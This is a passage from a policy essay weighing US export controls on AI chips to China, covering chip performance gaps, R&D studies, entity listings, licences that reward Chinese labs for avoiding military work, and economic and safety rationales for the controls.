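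The usual reply is that Chinese chips are still falling behind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap would widen to seventeen times by 2027. Both sides can be right, since a Chinese company may buy more domestic chips simply because it can't get better ones. Supply is also short. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

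Studies of research spending don't settle whether controls help Chinese technology. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised the share of resources that Chinese companies put into research by about 17 percent in the following year, partly through subsidies, but had little or negative effect on what that research produced. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending.

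Beijing has turned away chips it could have had. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China although it holds some American licences. Beijing is therefore likely to support its own chipmakers whatever Washington does, so it would be wrong to attribute all of their progress to export controls.

Suppose the critics are right that Chinese chipmaking succeeds only because of strict controls. Rhodium Group projects that the American lead in compute would then be fivefold in 2030, the same as if Washington traded more freely and Chinese chipmaking did badly. So even on the assumption most favourable to the critics, strict controls would leave the United States with about the same lead in 2030 as freer trade would, after a much larger lead around 2027. This supports strict controls if the next few years are decisive. The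 support is weaker if what matters is China's position after 2030, because China would by then also have a strong chip industry that Washington couldn't influence.

### Companies that do no military work

A country-wide limit treats a lab that has refused every military contract the same as one that seeks them. ITIF, a Washington think tank with corporate supporters, accepts that the United States should keep advanced AI from the Chinese military but calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease" (ITIF 2025). Its president repeated the objection in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro 2026), after a report of hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies had tried to get advanced Nvidia chips.

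A country-wide limit also takes away a possible reason to stay out of military work, because a lab gets the same chips whether or not it works with the army. The average PLA contract for a private supplier is about $170,000, which would buy eight or nine H100s at the price Amodei's figures imply. If access instead depended on staying out of military work, a lab that could buy even a thousand chips that way would have a good commercial reason to stay out.

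This is a real loss, but it affects only the routes where the lab has a choice. A company that wants American chips might decline to send engineers to a missile institute. It can't stop the institute from downloading a model it has published, and it probably can't refuse the police or the intelligence services. So the incentive is worth keeping if the main danger is direct technical support, but worth much less if the main danger is open release or compelled transfer.

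### Lost sales and influence

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024 from the H20, the chip it designed for China to comply with the controls, according to Brookings. Such revenue can fund research, so losing it might eventually weaken the American lead. Bankers have paused a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

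The evidence from earlier controls is mixed. In *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, Bai and Li (2026) studied 545 American companies between 2015 and 2023, some of which supplied Huawei before or after its listing. Neither the suppliers that left nor those that stayed became significantly less profitable than their peers, and companies that began supplying Huawei after the listing did better. But suppliers with plenty of other customers were the most likely to leave, so the study doesn't show that every supplier could leave without losing profit. Albertson and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Crosignani and others, which found that affected American suppliers lost market value, profits and jobs, while the Chinese companies found new suppliers.

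Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, which gives Washington influence. This works only if China lets its companies become dependent. Beijing is holding back H200s, so a licence to sell them brings in less money and influence than it seems to, and the United States gives up less by refusing one.

Lists can also provoke retaliation, since they give Beijing specific grievances. After the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, China's finance ministry barred government buyers from purchasing from 46 American companies in certain projects, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The law firm expects little immediate commercial effect. But if even a list that restricts no exports brings retaliation, the illustrative cost of 2 for a named list may be too low.

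Besides these two options, the US can list smugglers. Rhodium Group notes that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling, and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. Listing a smuggler doesn't require judging which Chinese labs help the army, and it raises *r* for the country-wide limit.

### Licences that reward abstention

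A licence could give a Chinese company more computing power for as long as it stayed out of military work. A 2007 rule set a precedent for rewarding openness by letting Chinese companies become "validated end-users", which could receive certain goods without individual licences. American rules also punish secrecy. A company on the Commerce Department's Unverified List is supposed to move to the Entity List if it refuses an inspection for 60 days.

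A modern version might release chips in small batches, each depending on an inspection of the last. The main difficulty is checking what a company does with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing controls assume someone can verify a chip's use after the sale but provide no way to do so.

Conditions on the use of American computing power would be easier to enforce if Chinese companies rented it than if they bought the hardware. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, they get it through large American cloud providers. The provider could end the service the same day if a customer broke its promise, and the Chinese state couldn't requisition a data centre in another country. But the provider would still have trouble recognising military work, and the customer would take the trained model back to China.

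Under the November rule, BIS decides data centres' applications case by case, so it could, without a new law, approve more computing power for companies that accept inspections.

Such an arrangement is useful only if a Chinese company can make a credible promise. Lawfare doubts that sanctions could influence individual companies in this way, because every company offering generative AI in China had to meet the state's content and security standards to enter the market. This is a good reason not to treat the labs as independent of the state. However, meeting those standards does not mean a company has agreed to work for the army, and Chinese companies have resisted officials on other matters.

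The harder problem is that keeping the promise depends partly on the state. Suppose the licence is worth 50 to Beijing, again in illustrative units, and there is a 20 percent chance that Washington would discover a violation and withdraw the licence. Asking the company for help then carries an expected loss of 10. If the army wants help with office software worth 2, officials have good reason to leave the company alone, especially when a contractor can do the job. If first access to a company model that can break into foreign networks is worth 60, they will ask. To deter that request at the same chance of discovery, the licence would have to be worth 300.

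A Chinese company could make a fairly credible promise about routine military work, because both the company and the state would lose if the promise were broken. It couldn't credibly promise anything about the breakthrough that worries Amodei most, or about its conduct in a war, when Washington would probably cancel the licence anyway. Licences that rely on such promises might reduce everyday technical support for the PLA, but they would do little to stop the state from getting first access to a breakthrough.

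### Controls that don't depend on sharing

Someone could support chip limits even if *p* were zero and no lab ever gave the PLA anything. One reason would be to slow the use of AI throughout the Chinese economy. A richer country can afford a stronger army, so slower growth would eventually weaken the PLA.

American officials have not openly defended this aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its November rule was meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions on sensitive technology, and that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Morrison Foerster describes the controls more broadly, as part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies need for frontier AI "for military and civilian purposes".

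The economic argument needs its own defence because it counts some of the controls' harms as benefits. If the aim is to weaken the PLA, a drug that a Chinese hospital discovers late, or a factory that stays inefficient, is an unfortunate side effect and belongs in *C*. If the aim is to slow the economy, the inefficient factory is the intended result. Supporters of that aim would have to justify keeping more than a billion people poorer than they could be. Amodei can't easily make this argument, since he wants China to enjoy the civilian benefits of AI. Supporters would also have to accept that no change in the conduct of Chinese companies could end the controls, so those companies would have nothing to gain by withholding military advances from the state.

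It is also doubtful that chip controls would work for this purpose. Luong argues that they mainly affect frontier model training and are poorly suited to stopping China from using AI across its factories, which also supply data that foreign companies can't easily get. Open models reduce the computing power needed for such uses. A control could therefore have a fairly high *r* against frontier training but a low one against economic growth.

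Another reason for controls is safety. Amodei has argued since September that a longer American lead would leave more time for caution. This works only if American labs use the lead to be careful rather than to race further ahead. Supporters therefore need evidence about what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would do with the extra months, which research on Chinese companies cannot provide.
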